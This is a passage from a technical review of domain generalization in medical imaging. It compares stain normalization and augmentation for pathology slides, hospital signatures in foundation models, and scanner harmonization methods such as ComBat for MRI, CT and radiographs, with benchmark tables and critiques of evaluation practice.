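Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, question the goal of relying only on features that behave the same everywhere. If X_s stands for these stable features and X_u for the rest of the image, then at any hospital e the remaining uncertainty about the correct answer Y satisfies

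H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

provided that X_u contains some additional information. A model that uses only stable features therefore can't match the best model for that hospital. But the best way to use X_u differs between hospitals, and developers don't know the right one for a hospital they have never seen. The inequality shows what a model gives up by ignoring X_u, but doesn't guarantee that a model using it will do better at a new hospital.

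MaskGen gives the network both the image and stable features from a second, fixed network. It hides some of these inputs at random during training, so the network can't learn to depend on the image alone. The tests covered segmentation of organs and other structures, not diagnosis. For prostate MRI at new sites, MaskGen had a Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline (100 is perfect), of 84.7, compared with 83.0 for ordinary training (ERM). With only five training patients, MaskGen scored 64.2, compared with 27.8 for ERM and 53.2 for the best competing method.

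Diaz and colleagues tuned the main setting of each competing method and gave all of them the same strong augmentation. They also tested nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, with its standard network and augmentation. nnU-Net scored 71.6 on the larger prostate dataset, 11.4 points below their own ERM network. Both used ordinary training, so the network and training setup made a much larger difference there than MaskGen, which added 1.7 points.

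## Stain normalization and stain augmentation for tissue slides

At Camelyon17's test hospital, general-purpose methods such as CORAL and GroupDRO did no better than ordinary training (ERM). Corrections that target slide colour have done much better on this dataset, with gains of more than 10 percentage points in several studies. However, networks can still identify which hospital a slide came from after software has standardised its colours.

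### Why slides differ in colour

The two standard tissue stains are hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact colours depend on the age of the dyes and how long the tissue spent in fixative, as well as the differences in recipe, timing and scanners described earlier. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (Wagner, Khalili and colleagues, 2021) notes that colours also vary within a single laboratory.

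If a hospital with pinker slides supplied most of the tumours, a network can learn that pink means tumour. Even without such a link, a network trained only on pink slides may misclassify purple ones. Camelyon17-WILDS mostly measures the harm from unfamiliar colours, so a correction can do well on it without removing a site shortcut.

### Macenko normalization step by step

*Stain normalization* recolours slides so that they all look as if they came from the same laboratory. The Macenko method, published in 2009, relies on a law of optics that Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, writes for each pixel j as

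I_j = I₀ · exp(−W h_j)

Here I_j is the pixel's brightness in red, green and blue, and I₀ is the brightness of blank glass. W has one column per stain, which gives the proportions in which that stain absorbs the three colours. The two numbers in h_j are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin at that pixel. The software then works as follows:

1. It converts brightness to *optical density*, −ln(I_j / I₀). A pixel that lets through half the green light has an optical density of 0.69 in green. Twice as much stain lets through only a quarter of the light, which gives 1.39. Optical density therefore doubles when the stain doubles, which brightness does not.
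2. It drops the pixels that are nearly blank.
3. It finds the two stain directions. Each remaining pixel is a point in a space with red, green and blue optical density as its axes. Pixels with only hematoxylin lie along one line from the origin, pixels with only eosin lie along another, and mixtures lie between them. The software fits a plane to the points and takes the two edges of the fan as the columns of W, ignoring the most extreme pixels.
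4. It calculates the amounts h_j by least squares.
5. It rescales the amounts to a reference slide. If the 99th percentile for hematoxylin is 2.0 on this slide and 1.5 on the reference, it multiplies every hematoxylin amount by 0.75.
6. It combines the new amounts with the reference slide's W and converts the result back to brightness.

The rescaling step can't distinguish heavy staining by the laboratory from tissue that takes up more dye. Unusually dark nuclei are one sign of cancer, so normalization may make some evidence of the disease less visible. Hong also points out that the result depends on the choice of reference slide.

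Reinhard normalization is simpler. It converts the image to a different colour space, then shifts and rescales each channel until its average and spread match those of the reference.

### Randomizing the stain instead

Normalization is meant to remove the colour difference, and every new slide has to go through the same software. *Stain augmentation*, which requires no such processing of new slides, randomly changes the stain of each training image so that colour no longer helps to predict the label and the network learns to handle many laboratories' styles.

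The usual form, *stain jitter*, separates the two stains as above and replaces each amount h with

h′ = αh + β

where α is a random number between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, and β is a random number between −σ and σ. Developers choose the strength σ.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, give a mathematical reason why stain augmentation should help when there are few training hospitals. They analyse a simple linear model in which p image features vary between hospitals, some useful for the diagnosis and some not. With D training hospitals, where D is less than p, a model trained without augmentation has an excess error at new hospitals at least (1 − D/p) times that of a model that ignores all p features. In their simulations, 5 features were useful and 500 were not. With three training hospitals, the unaugmented model's excess error is therefore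 at least 99.4% of the other model's, so it gets almost no benefit from the useful features. Randomizing the 500 useless features leaves only 5 to learn, and the error then falls quickly as developers add hospitals.

Randomizing everything that differs between hospitals would be a mistake. In Camelyon17-WILDS, nearly half the patients at one training hospital had later-stage cancer, while most patients at the other two had earlier-stage cancer. Tumour features that vary with stage therefore differ between hospitals, but they are still useful for finding the tumour. Stain jitter preserves these features because it changes only the colour.

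Gao and colleagues found that stain jitter reached 90.5% accuracy at the test hospital. The best of the other methods they tried, which included general image augmentations, CORAL and IRM, reached 75.3%. The gain was much smaller for CLIP, a large network pretrained on captioned images from the internet. Its accuracy was 96.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.1% with stain jitter.

### Training on the hardest colours

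Hong's method, CASA, replaces random stain changes with changes chosen to make the network's error as large as possible. For each batch of images, it adjusts the stain directions and amounts in five small steps, then trains the network on the altered images. Based on 1,000 training images, it lets the stain directions turn by up to 20.2 degrees and the amounts change by up to 98.7%.

The table shows accuracy at the Camelyon17-WILDS test hospital, averaged over five training runs, with the spread between runs in brackets. All the networks were DenseNet-121s trained from scratch.

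| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CASA | 93.9% (1.6) |
| Strong stain jitter (σ = 0.2) | 88.4% (7.3) |
| Light stain jitter (σ = 0.05) | 80.4% (6.6) |
| Macenko normalization | 78.0% (14.7) |
| Adversarial training against a site classifier | 69.8% (4.1) |
| ERM | 63.9% (11.3) |
| AdvST (adversarial changes to hue, contrast and sharpness) | 56.4% (7.1) |

If the spreads are standard deviations, strong stain jitter beat ERM by about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. CASA's lead of 5.5 points over strong jitter is only about 1.6 standard errors, and Macenko's lead of 14.1 points over ERM is about 1.7. CASA's more convincing advantage is its consistency, because a developer who trains a single network with strong jitter could easily get one 7 points worse than average. Like CASA, AdvST searches for harmful changes, but it doesn't vary the stains, and it scored below ERM.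 The choice of what to vary therefore seems to matter at least as much as the search.

Hong also offers a guarantee that each stain property of a new hospital will fall within CASA's limits with at least 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the new hospital's images come from the same population as the 1,000 calibration images. Those images came from only three hospitals, the ones used for training, so they are weak evidence of how a fourth stains its slides. Measuring the range of real staining would be a better basis. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) propose such a test in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, which simulates measured staining conditions and records how a model's performance changes.

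### Training at one hospital and testing at the others

In *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024) set a harder task by training networks on images from one Camelyon17 hospital and testing them on images from the other four. They trained ten networks for each training hospital. Their general colour augmentation varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and also blurred the images.

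They also proposed a correction based on the shape of cell nuclei. Software outlines the nuclei in each training image to make a black-and-white mask, which contains no stain colour. The network learns to diagnose both the image and its mask, with a penalty for representing the two differently. It doesn't need masks after training. *MorphGen* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by pulling each image's representation towards that of its own mask during training and pushing it away from those of other images' masks.

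The table gives average accuracy at the other Camelyon17 hospitals and on two further collections, BCSS (breast tumours) and Ocelot (tumours from six other organs).

| Method | Other Camelyon17 hospitals | BCSS | Ocelot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.4% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| Macenko normalization | 73.3% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| Colour augmentation | 85.5% | 71.7% | 65.6% |
| Macenko and colour augmentation | 82.4% | 69.8% | 66.0% |
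| Nuclear masks and colour augmentation (Tomar and colleagues) | 91.8% | 78.8% | 70.6% |
| MorphGen | 95.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |

Colour augmentation raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by 23 points, about twice the gain from Macenko normalization. Using both was slightly less accurate than using augmentation alone. The effect of Macenko normalization varied greatly with the training hospital. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 85.9% for networks trained at one hospital but lowered it from 65.9% to 62.4% for those trained at another.

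Every method did worse on BCSS and Ocelot. Tomar and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have outlined tumours differently in BCSS, and the tissue is also different. Almost any epithelial cell in a lymph node is a tumour cell, but healthy breast tissue contains many epithelial cells. The two collections are still useful because Tomar and colleagues tested on them only once, at the end of the project, and so couldn't have tuned their methods to them.

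### Why figures from different papers don't line up

MorphGen scored 95.4% on Camelyon17, compared with 91.8% for the earlier mask method. The baseline results in the *MorphGen* paper match those of Tomar and colleagues almost digit for digit, including the spreads, so Khan and colleagues probably copied them instead of training the networks again. MorphGen used image tiles 512 pixels across instead of 270, trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 50, and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. Any of these differences could account for its 3.6-point lead. On BCSS, MorphGen scored slightly lower than the earlier method.

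Even ordinary training gives very different results on Camelyon17 from one study to the next:

| Study | Hospitals used for training | Network | ERM accuracy at unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar and colleagues | One at a time | ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs | 62.4% |
| Hong | Three | DenseNet-121, from scratch | 63.9% |
| Koh and colleagues | The same three | DenseNet-121, from scratch | 70.3% |
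| Sharshar and colleagues | Each hospital held out in turn | DenseNet-121, from scratch | 77.9% |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Each hospital held out in turn | Pretrained on photographs | 90.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | Three | CLIP, pretrained on captioned images | 96.0% |

These baselines differ by up to 34 points, which is more than any correction added in these studies. The two studies with the same network and training hospitals differ by 6.4 points. This is partly because Hong averages accuracy over slides, although chance variation between training runs could explain a difference of that size. A correction's accuracy means little without the ERM result from the same experiment. The size of the gain doesn't transfer between papers either, because a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement.

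### What normalization leaves behind

Howard and colleagues corrected the colours of slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested again whether networks could identify the hospital that submitted each slide. The average AUC was still above 0.85 for all six cancers with every normalization method they tried. Converting the slides to greyscale lowered the AUC the most.

One reason is that normalization can leave differences in texture between hospitals. Howard and colleagues measured colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, and texture statistics, which describe how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. On breast cancer slides, normalization made some colour statistics more alike across hospitals but hardly changed the texture statistics. After normalization, every texture statistic differed more between hospitals than any colour statistic did. The researchers advise against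 standardising texture too, because it is closely tied to the biology of the tumour.

Normalization doesn't fully remove colour differences either. In another experiment, the researchers took slides from 69 patients at one hospital and applied an artificial staining change to 23 of them. A network picked out the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00. The most effective normalization method lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

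Colour augmentation also leaves traces of the source hospital. Wagner and colleagues compared the colours of images from the five Camelyon17 hospitals using a score that is 0 when the hospitals form separate clusters and 1 when they mix completely. The score was 0.20 for the original images and 0.48 after ordinary colour jitter. It rose to 0.85 with their method, HistAuGAN, which uses a generative network to redraw each image in another hospital's style. HistAuGAN also gave the best tumour detection at hospitals left out of the classifier's training. However, the released version of the generative network was trained on images from all five hospitals. If the researchers used that version in their test, the test hospitals' images had influenced the augmentation. A pathologist also judged 5 of 40 redrawn images unfit for diagnosis.

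### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Since colour correction didn't hide the hospital, Howard and colleagues changed the test. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and the test folds. In *preserved-site cross-validation*, all of a hospital's slides go into the same fold, so the network is always tested on hospitals it has not seen. Assigning hospitals at random could leave one fold with most of the positive cases. The researchers therefore used quadratic programming to find the assignment that minimises

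Σ_f Σ_y (n_fy − N_y / k)²

where n_fy is the number of patients with outcome y in fold f, N_y is the total number with that outcome, and k is the number of folds. The balance was perfect for 32 of 58 outcomes. It was off by more than 10 patients for 7 outcomes, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

Across the 58 outcomes, the AUC was on average 0.069 lower than in ordinary cross-validation. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 outcomes they had previously been able to predict. The AUC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, and the AUC for mutations in the RHOA gene in head and neck cancer fell from 0.733 to 0.470. The AUC changed little for outcomes that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade.

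Normalization seemed to help at the unseen hospitals. Of the outcomes that were predictable in ordinary cross-validation, 35.7% became unpredictable at the unseen hospitals without normalization, compared with 26.8% with Reinhard and 17.5% with Macenko. Macenko may therefore reduce a network's reliance on the hospital, even though the hospital remains easy to identify. These percentages don't directly compare AUCs at the unseen hospitals, because each is based only on the outcomes that method could predict in cross-validation.

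The method needs no outside data, which makes it practical for rare cancers. It can still miss a signature shared by the whole archive or hide a real biological link that exists at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues still consider testing on a separate dataset the gold standard.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine foundation models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* and found that none ignored staining, even though such models learn from slides from many laboratories, often with colour augmentation. A simple classifier using the models' features told two Dutch hospitals apart almost perfectly. After Macenko or Reinhard normalization, it still identified the hospital correctly more than 97% of the time for most models.

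The researchers then ran a stress test on the same two hospitals. When tumour was equally common at both in the training data, classifiers built on the models detected it with over 90% accuracy. When all the training tumours came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other, accuracy on test images with the opposite pairing fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Normalization raised these scores, but not above 50%. Unlike Camelyon17-WILDS, this tests a site shortcut directly, and normalization clearly failed. Colour correction seems to be much better at preparing a network for unfamiliar slides than at stopping it from relying on a strong link between hospital and diagnosis.

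*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* measures how strongly ten models group images by cancer type compared with hospital. For each image, it finds the 50 others with the most similar features, then divides the number from the same type of cancer by the number from the same hospital. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. The lowest ratio among the well-known models was 0.74, for Phikon-v2. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading images came from the same hospital as the test image, compared with 20% expected by chance.

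Newer models still encode which hospital a slide came from. In June 2026, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, announced results from the PathoROB benchmark of 20 foundation models. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger models trained on more varied data did best on the benchmark, as did models that had also learned from text. Correcting the features after the models had computed them substantially reduced errors caused by hospital differences but did not eliminate them.

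Batch correction methods such as ComBat are hard to use at a new hospital because they need statistics from each hospital, so the new one has to supply slides before anyone can correct its features. ComBat also lowered the score in most of the comparisons by Carretero and colleagues described earlier.

Fine-tuning the foundation model avoids this requirement. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents SPECTRA, which uses a public collection of the same tissues stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The model is trained to match a small patch of tissue in one version to the corresponding patch among 900 candidates from another version. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help identify the match.

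SPECTRA raised the PathoROB robustness index of all seven models it was applied to, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The index is the fraction of similar images that have the same cancer type, counting only those that share either the cancer type or the hospital, but not both. Part of the gain may come from selection, because the developers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep.

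The accuracy of simple classifiers on the same benchmark barely changed (−0.005 to +0.003). A representation can therefore become much less organised by hospital without making diagnosis more accurate. SPECTRA raised the average AUC of all seven models across 38 tasks from a separate tumour archive, but an average over so many tasks doesn't show how a classifier trained at one hospital would perform at another.

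## Harmonizing scanners in MRI, CT and radiography

*Harmonization* adjusts for differences between scanners, much as stain normalization does for differences between tissue laboratories. Some methods change the images, while others adjust measurements that software has taken from them, such as tumour texture or the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Both kinds can make data from different scanners more alike, but there is little evidence that they improve diagnosis at a new hospital.

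### Standardizing brightness and contrast

The simplest method gives every image the same average brightness and the same spread. Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan (2025), in *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model*, do this for chest radiographs with brightness values from 0 to 255:

new value = (old value − image average) / image standard deviation × 57.1 + 121.8

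The two constants come from normal radiographs in ChestX-ray14. If an image's pixel values average 150 with a standard deviation of 40, a pixel value of 180 becomes about 165. The calculation uses only the image itself, so any hospital can run it. However, fluid in the lungs raises the average brightness, and the formula then darkens the whole image, including the healthy parts. Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan combined this step with cropping and generally got higher accuracy, but they trained and validated on different patients within each collection, so the test was internal.

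*Histogram matching* adjusts an image's whole range of brightness to match a reference image. If the median pixel value is 90 in the new image and 110 in the reference, the software changes 90 to 110, and it matches other percentiles in the same way.

In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) tested whether careful processing hides which site a brain MRI scan came from. They took 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, and matched the two groups by age and sex. Both studies used Siemens scanners with the same field strength and very similar settings. They removed the skull from each image, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains and standardized the intensities.

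A simple classifier still identified the source study for 97.0% of the scans. When the alignment also stretched the brains to a common size, accuracy rose to 98.8%, possibly because resampling leaves its own traces. Histogram standardization led to similar results. Hospitals that pool ordinary clinical scans usually differ much more than these two studies did.

The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise a person's sex. With stretched brain images, a classifier trained on UK Biobank was right for 62.2% of Cam-CAN scans, compared with 77.7% for one trained on Cam-CAN. When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, internal accuracy was 99.0%. The early COVID-19 detectors showed the same pattern with disease instead of sex.

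Agreeing on scan settings in advance doesn't remove the differences between scanners either. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes CT scans of a phantom, an object that imitates a human body. The 268 image series made with a shared protocol and dose still clustered by manufacturer and scanner model, and differences between patients can't explain this because only the phantom was scanned.

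### Translating images from one scanner to another

Neural networks can learn more complicated changes. Generative adversarial networks, which DeGrave and colleagues used to alter radiographs, can also make one machine's scans look like another's. *Correcting differences in multi-site neuroimaging data using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that this removed most site effects without an apparent loss of classification accuracy. In *Learning multi-site harmonization of magnetic resonance images without traveling human phantoms*, Liu and Yap (2024) separate a scan's anatomy from its scanner-specific appearance and recombine the anatomy with another site's appearance, so the same people don't need to be scanned on every machine. Their results show that the images are realistic, but this doesn't establish that they improve diagnosis.

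Translating scans from one scanner's style to another's is risky when site and disease are linked. If one scanner's patients are mostly sick and the other's mostly healthy, the network trained to tell translated scans from real ones can use signs of disease to do so. The network that translates the scans then learns to add or erase those signs.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, avoid redrawing by allowing only changes to the overall tone. For each image, a small network chooses several numbers α between −1 and 1, and the software applies them one after another to every pixel I, on a scale from 0 to 1:

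new I = I + α · I · (1 − I)

With α = 0.5, a pixel value of 0.40 becomes 0.52. Pixels that start with equal values always end with equal values, so the method can't add a lesion.

The researchers trained a pneumonia classifier on radiographs from one scanner and tested it on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients from another. Without correction, it caught 97.0% of pneumonia cases, and 55.3% of the images it flagged showed pneumonia. Correction changed these figures to 73.3% and 71.0%. It therefore reduced the number of healthy patients flagged from about 78 to 30, but increased missed cases from 3 to about 27.

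Raising the threshold of the uncorrected classifier might have had much the same effect, but the study reports no AUC for pneumonia, so this can't be checked. For grading breast density on mammograms, the AUC on one scanner rose from 0.80 with the usual display settings to 0.89 with the correction. On another scanner, it stayed at 0.90.

The correction in the pneumonia test was trained on 800 labelled images from the same scanner it was tested on. A hospital with 800 labelled images could also use them to reset the threshold or retrain the classifier, but the study doesn't compare these options. Neither of these radiograph studies shows whether harmonization helps at a hospital that supplied no images.

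### ComBat with two scanners

The most common method for measurements is ComBat, which geneticists developed to combine laboratory batches. It assumes that a measurement y from site i is

y = α + βX + γᵢ + δᵢε

Here α is the overall mean, and βX is the effect of known traits (*covariates*) such as age. The site shifts the measurement by γᵢ and multiplies the remaining variation ε by δᵢ. ComBat estimates these quantities from the pooled data, then calculates

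y* = (y − α − βX − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + βX

Suppose the expected cortical thickness at a patient's age is 2.50 mm. Scanner A reads 0.20 mm too low and shrinks individual differences (γ = −0.20, δ = 0.8), while scanner B reads 0.20 mm too high and stretches them (γ = 0.20, δ = 1.25). A patient of that age measures 2.14 mm on scanner A, and another measures 2.45 mm on scanner B:

- Scanner A: (2.14 − 2.50 + 0.20) / 0.8 + 2.50 = 2.30 mm
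- Scanner B: (2.45 − 2.50 − 0.20) / 1.25 + 2.50 = 2.30 mm

The two patients have equally thin cortices for their age, which was not apparent from the raw measurements. Estimates of γ and δ are noisy when there are few patients per site, so ComBat moves each estimate towards the average estimate for similar measurements at the same site.

### What a new hospital would have to supply

As with tissue slides, a new hospital has to supply scans before ComBat can correct for its scanners, so ComBat is a form of domain adaptation. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) cites earlier advice to use at least 20 people per site for one kind of brain MRI and 30 for PET scans.

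ComBat can also mistake the effects of disease for those of a scanner. If a new hospital's patients have thin cortices because many of them have dementia, ComBat attributes part of the thinning to the scanner and removes it. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) uses a small neural network to filter out likely patients before estimating the site effect. This reduced harmonization errors across six neurological conditions, but the researchers left the effect on disease classification to future work.

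Even perfect estimates of γ and δ may not raise the AUC much. If a trained classifier adds up weighted measurements and every patient at the new hospital has the same scanner, subtracting γ changes all the scores by the same amount, which affects the threshold but not the AUC. Only the rescaling by δ can change the order of the patients' scores, and therefore the AUC.

### When disease differs between sites

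Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and 100 patients each, with 80 sick at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. The disease lowers a measurement by 10 units. The average is then 6 units lower at A, and ComBat treats this as a scanner difference if the diagnosis is not included in its model. After it equalizes the two averages, sick patients across both hospitals average only 6.4 units below healthy ones. Healthy patients at A now average 6 units above healthy patients at B, though they did not differ before. If all the sick patients were at A and all the healthy ones at B, the correction would remove the whole difference between sick and healthy.

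Developers can protect the disease signal by including the diagnosis among the covariates X, but this creates another problem. Rearranging the correction formula gives

y* = y/δᵢ + (1 − 1/δᵢ)(α + βX) − γᵢ/δᵢ

Unless δᵢ is 1, the corrected measurement depends on the diagnosis directly, as well as through the scan. If the disease thins the cortex by 0.30 mm and δᵢ is 1.25, the formula lowers a sick patient's value by 0.06 mm because the patient is recorded as sick. A classifier could pick up this label-dependent shift in an internal test. Doctors at a new hospital can't use the formula because they don't know the diagnosis yet. Like resampling and recalibration, this approach fails when confounding is complete.

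Huchthausen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Training set augmentation and biology-aware harmonization improve radiomic models*, studied CT scans of lung nodules. Doctors give contrast agent more often when they suspect cancer, and tumours absorb more of it than healthy tissue. Before harmonization, 15.0% of 107 measurements were independent of the scan settings. This fell slightly to 13.2% after the researchers applied ComBat to all the training scans together, but rose to 93.5% when they harmonized three groups separately: early nodules, later benign ones and later malignant ones. They tested only on early nodules, which they had not divided by diagnosis, so the test scans needed no labels. The test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients.

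### Leakage from harmonizing before the split

Researchers often run ComBat on all their data before splitting it into training and test sets, which is another case of leakage through preprocessing. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, using brain MRI from 1,740 healthy people at 36 sites. They trained classifiers to identify the site from cortical thickness after fitting ComBat either to everyone's data or only to the training part of each cross-validation split. The table gives accuracy averaged over sites.

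| Age group | Sites | No harmonization | ComBat on everyone | ComBat on training data only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 11 | 45% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Adolescents | 9 | 45% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Adults | 12 | 40% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| All ages | 36 | 28% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

ComBat removed most of the site information with either fitting procedure. In children, fitting it to all participants made the site information seem to disappear completely, but the correct procedure showed that some remained.

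Leakage also made age predictions look slightly better. Across all ages, the typical error was 7.35 years with leakage and 7.55 years without it. The effect was larger in simulations with small sites. With 36 sites of 25 people each, the error was 7.3 years in the leaky test and 8.1 years in people held back from the start. With 250 people per site, the two errors were almost equal. The people held back came from the same simulated sites, so even the higher error doesn't measure how accurate the predictions would be on a new scanner.

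Marzi and colleagues provide software that prevents the leak by estimating the correction from the training data and applying the saved values to the test data.

### Training a network to forget the scanner

A network can also learn to discard scanner information from its own representation, with no separate correction of each scan. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, use a form of adversarial training with three steps for each batch of images:

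1. They train the network on its main task, here predicting age from brain MRI.
2. They hold the representation fixed and train a classifier to identify the scanner from it.
3. They hold that classifier fixed and change the representation until the classifier gives every scanner the same probability.

When training used three datasets, a classifier identified the scanner from the representation with 98% accuracy before unlearning and 34% afterwards, which is about the same as guessing.

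The researchers also trained on two datasets and tested on the third, which is an external test of age prediction. Unlearning gives each dataset equal weight, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary training that also weights them equally. The table gives the average error in years.

| Dataset left out | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, equal weights | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |
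| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |

Unlearning made almost no difference on the first two datasets. The gain on UK Biobank is large, but the figure needs checking because the paper gives exactly the same error and spread for a network that had UK Biobank in its training data, and slightly higher errors for two other networks that were also trained on it. A copying mistake in the table could explain this.

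In another experiment, Dinsdale and colleagues linked age to the scanner by choosing two training datasets whose age ranges overlapped by only ten years. They tested on people of all ages from the same two datasets. With ordinary training, the network's errors were 9.7 and 13.6 years. Unlearning on everyone reduced them to 4.2 and 4.3 years, and unlearning only on people in the shared age range reduced them to 3.9 and 4.0. For models that diagnose disease, they suggest applying the unlearning steps only to healthy people from each scanner, so that these steps don't train the network to discard signs of disease. This requires healthy people from every scanner, though they could come from a separate dataset.

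### Results for patients at new sites

Diagnosis can get worse even when harmonization makes images more similar. In *A Pre-trained Foundation Model Framework*, a 2025 study of rectal cancer, harmonization made MRI scans from different machines look more consistent, but one classifier's AUC for detecting whether a tumour had grown into nearby blood vessels fell from 0.76 to 0.64. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a 2025 survey, warns that task scores can mislead too, because a better score on one task can hide the loss of medical information that the task doesn't need.

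The most direct comparison at outside sites concerns treatment response, not diagnosis. In *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026) trained models on breast MRI from 980 patients to predict whether a tumour would disappear after drug treatment, then tested them on three other groups of patients. They corrected for recorded scan settings, such as manufacturer and slice thickness, instead of the hospital, so they could apply estimates from the training data to the new groups. Their own method, ParsiComBat, selects which settings to correct for and can select none. The table gives AUCs.

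| Outside group | Patients | No harmonization | ComBat for manufacturer | ComBat for all usable settings | ParsiComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 280 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.627 | 0.652 |
| ISPY1 | 167 | 0.677 | 0.669 | 0.704 | 0.687 |
| NACT | 64 | 0.585 | 0.547 | 0.583 | 0.605 |

ParsiComBat did not differ significantly from any alternative in any group, although it removed about half of the measured scanner effect in the training data. At Duke, the 95% confidence interval for its gain over no harmonization ran from −0.033 to 0.039, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

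Lozano-Montoya and colleagues offer three explanations. The models used only 3 to 11 measurements of the tumour, the scanner differences may have had little to do with treatment response, and estimates from the training data can't remove differences specific to the new centres.

Another option is to vary the scanner's apparent effect during training, as stain augmentation does for colour. Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, trained a network on one American collection to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. They processed all the scans identically, but the network's features still clustered by collection. Their method mixes the average, spread and skewness of the network's features for one scan with those for another, so the network can't rely on any one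 style.

The researchers chose all settings on the training collection and tested on three others. Over ten training runs, the average F1 score rose from 0.487 to 0.513 on the first, 0.557 to 0.609 on the second and 0.505 to 0.539 on the third. The first two gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result depends heavily on how the mixing is done, since an older version that mixes only the average and spread scored below ordinary training on all three collections.
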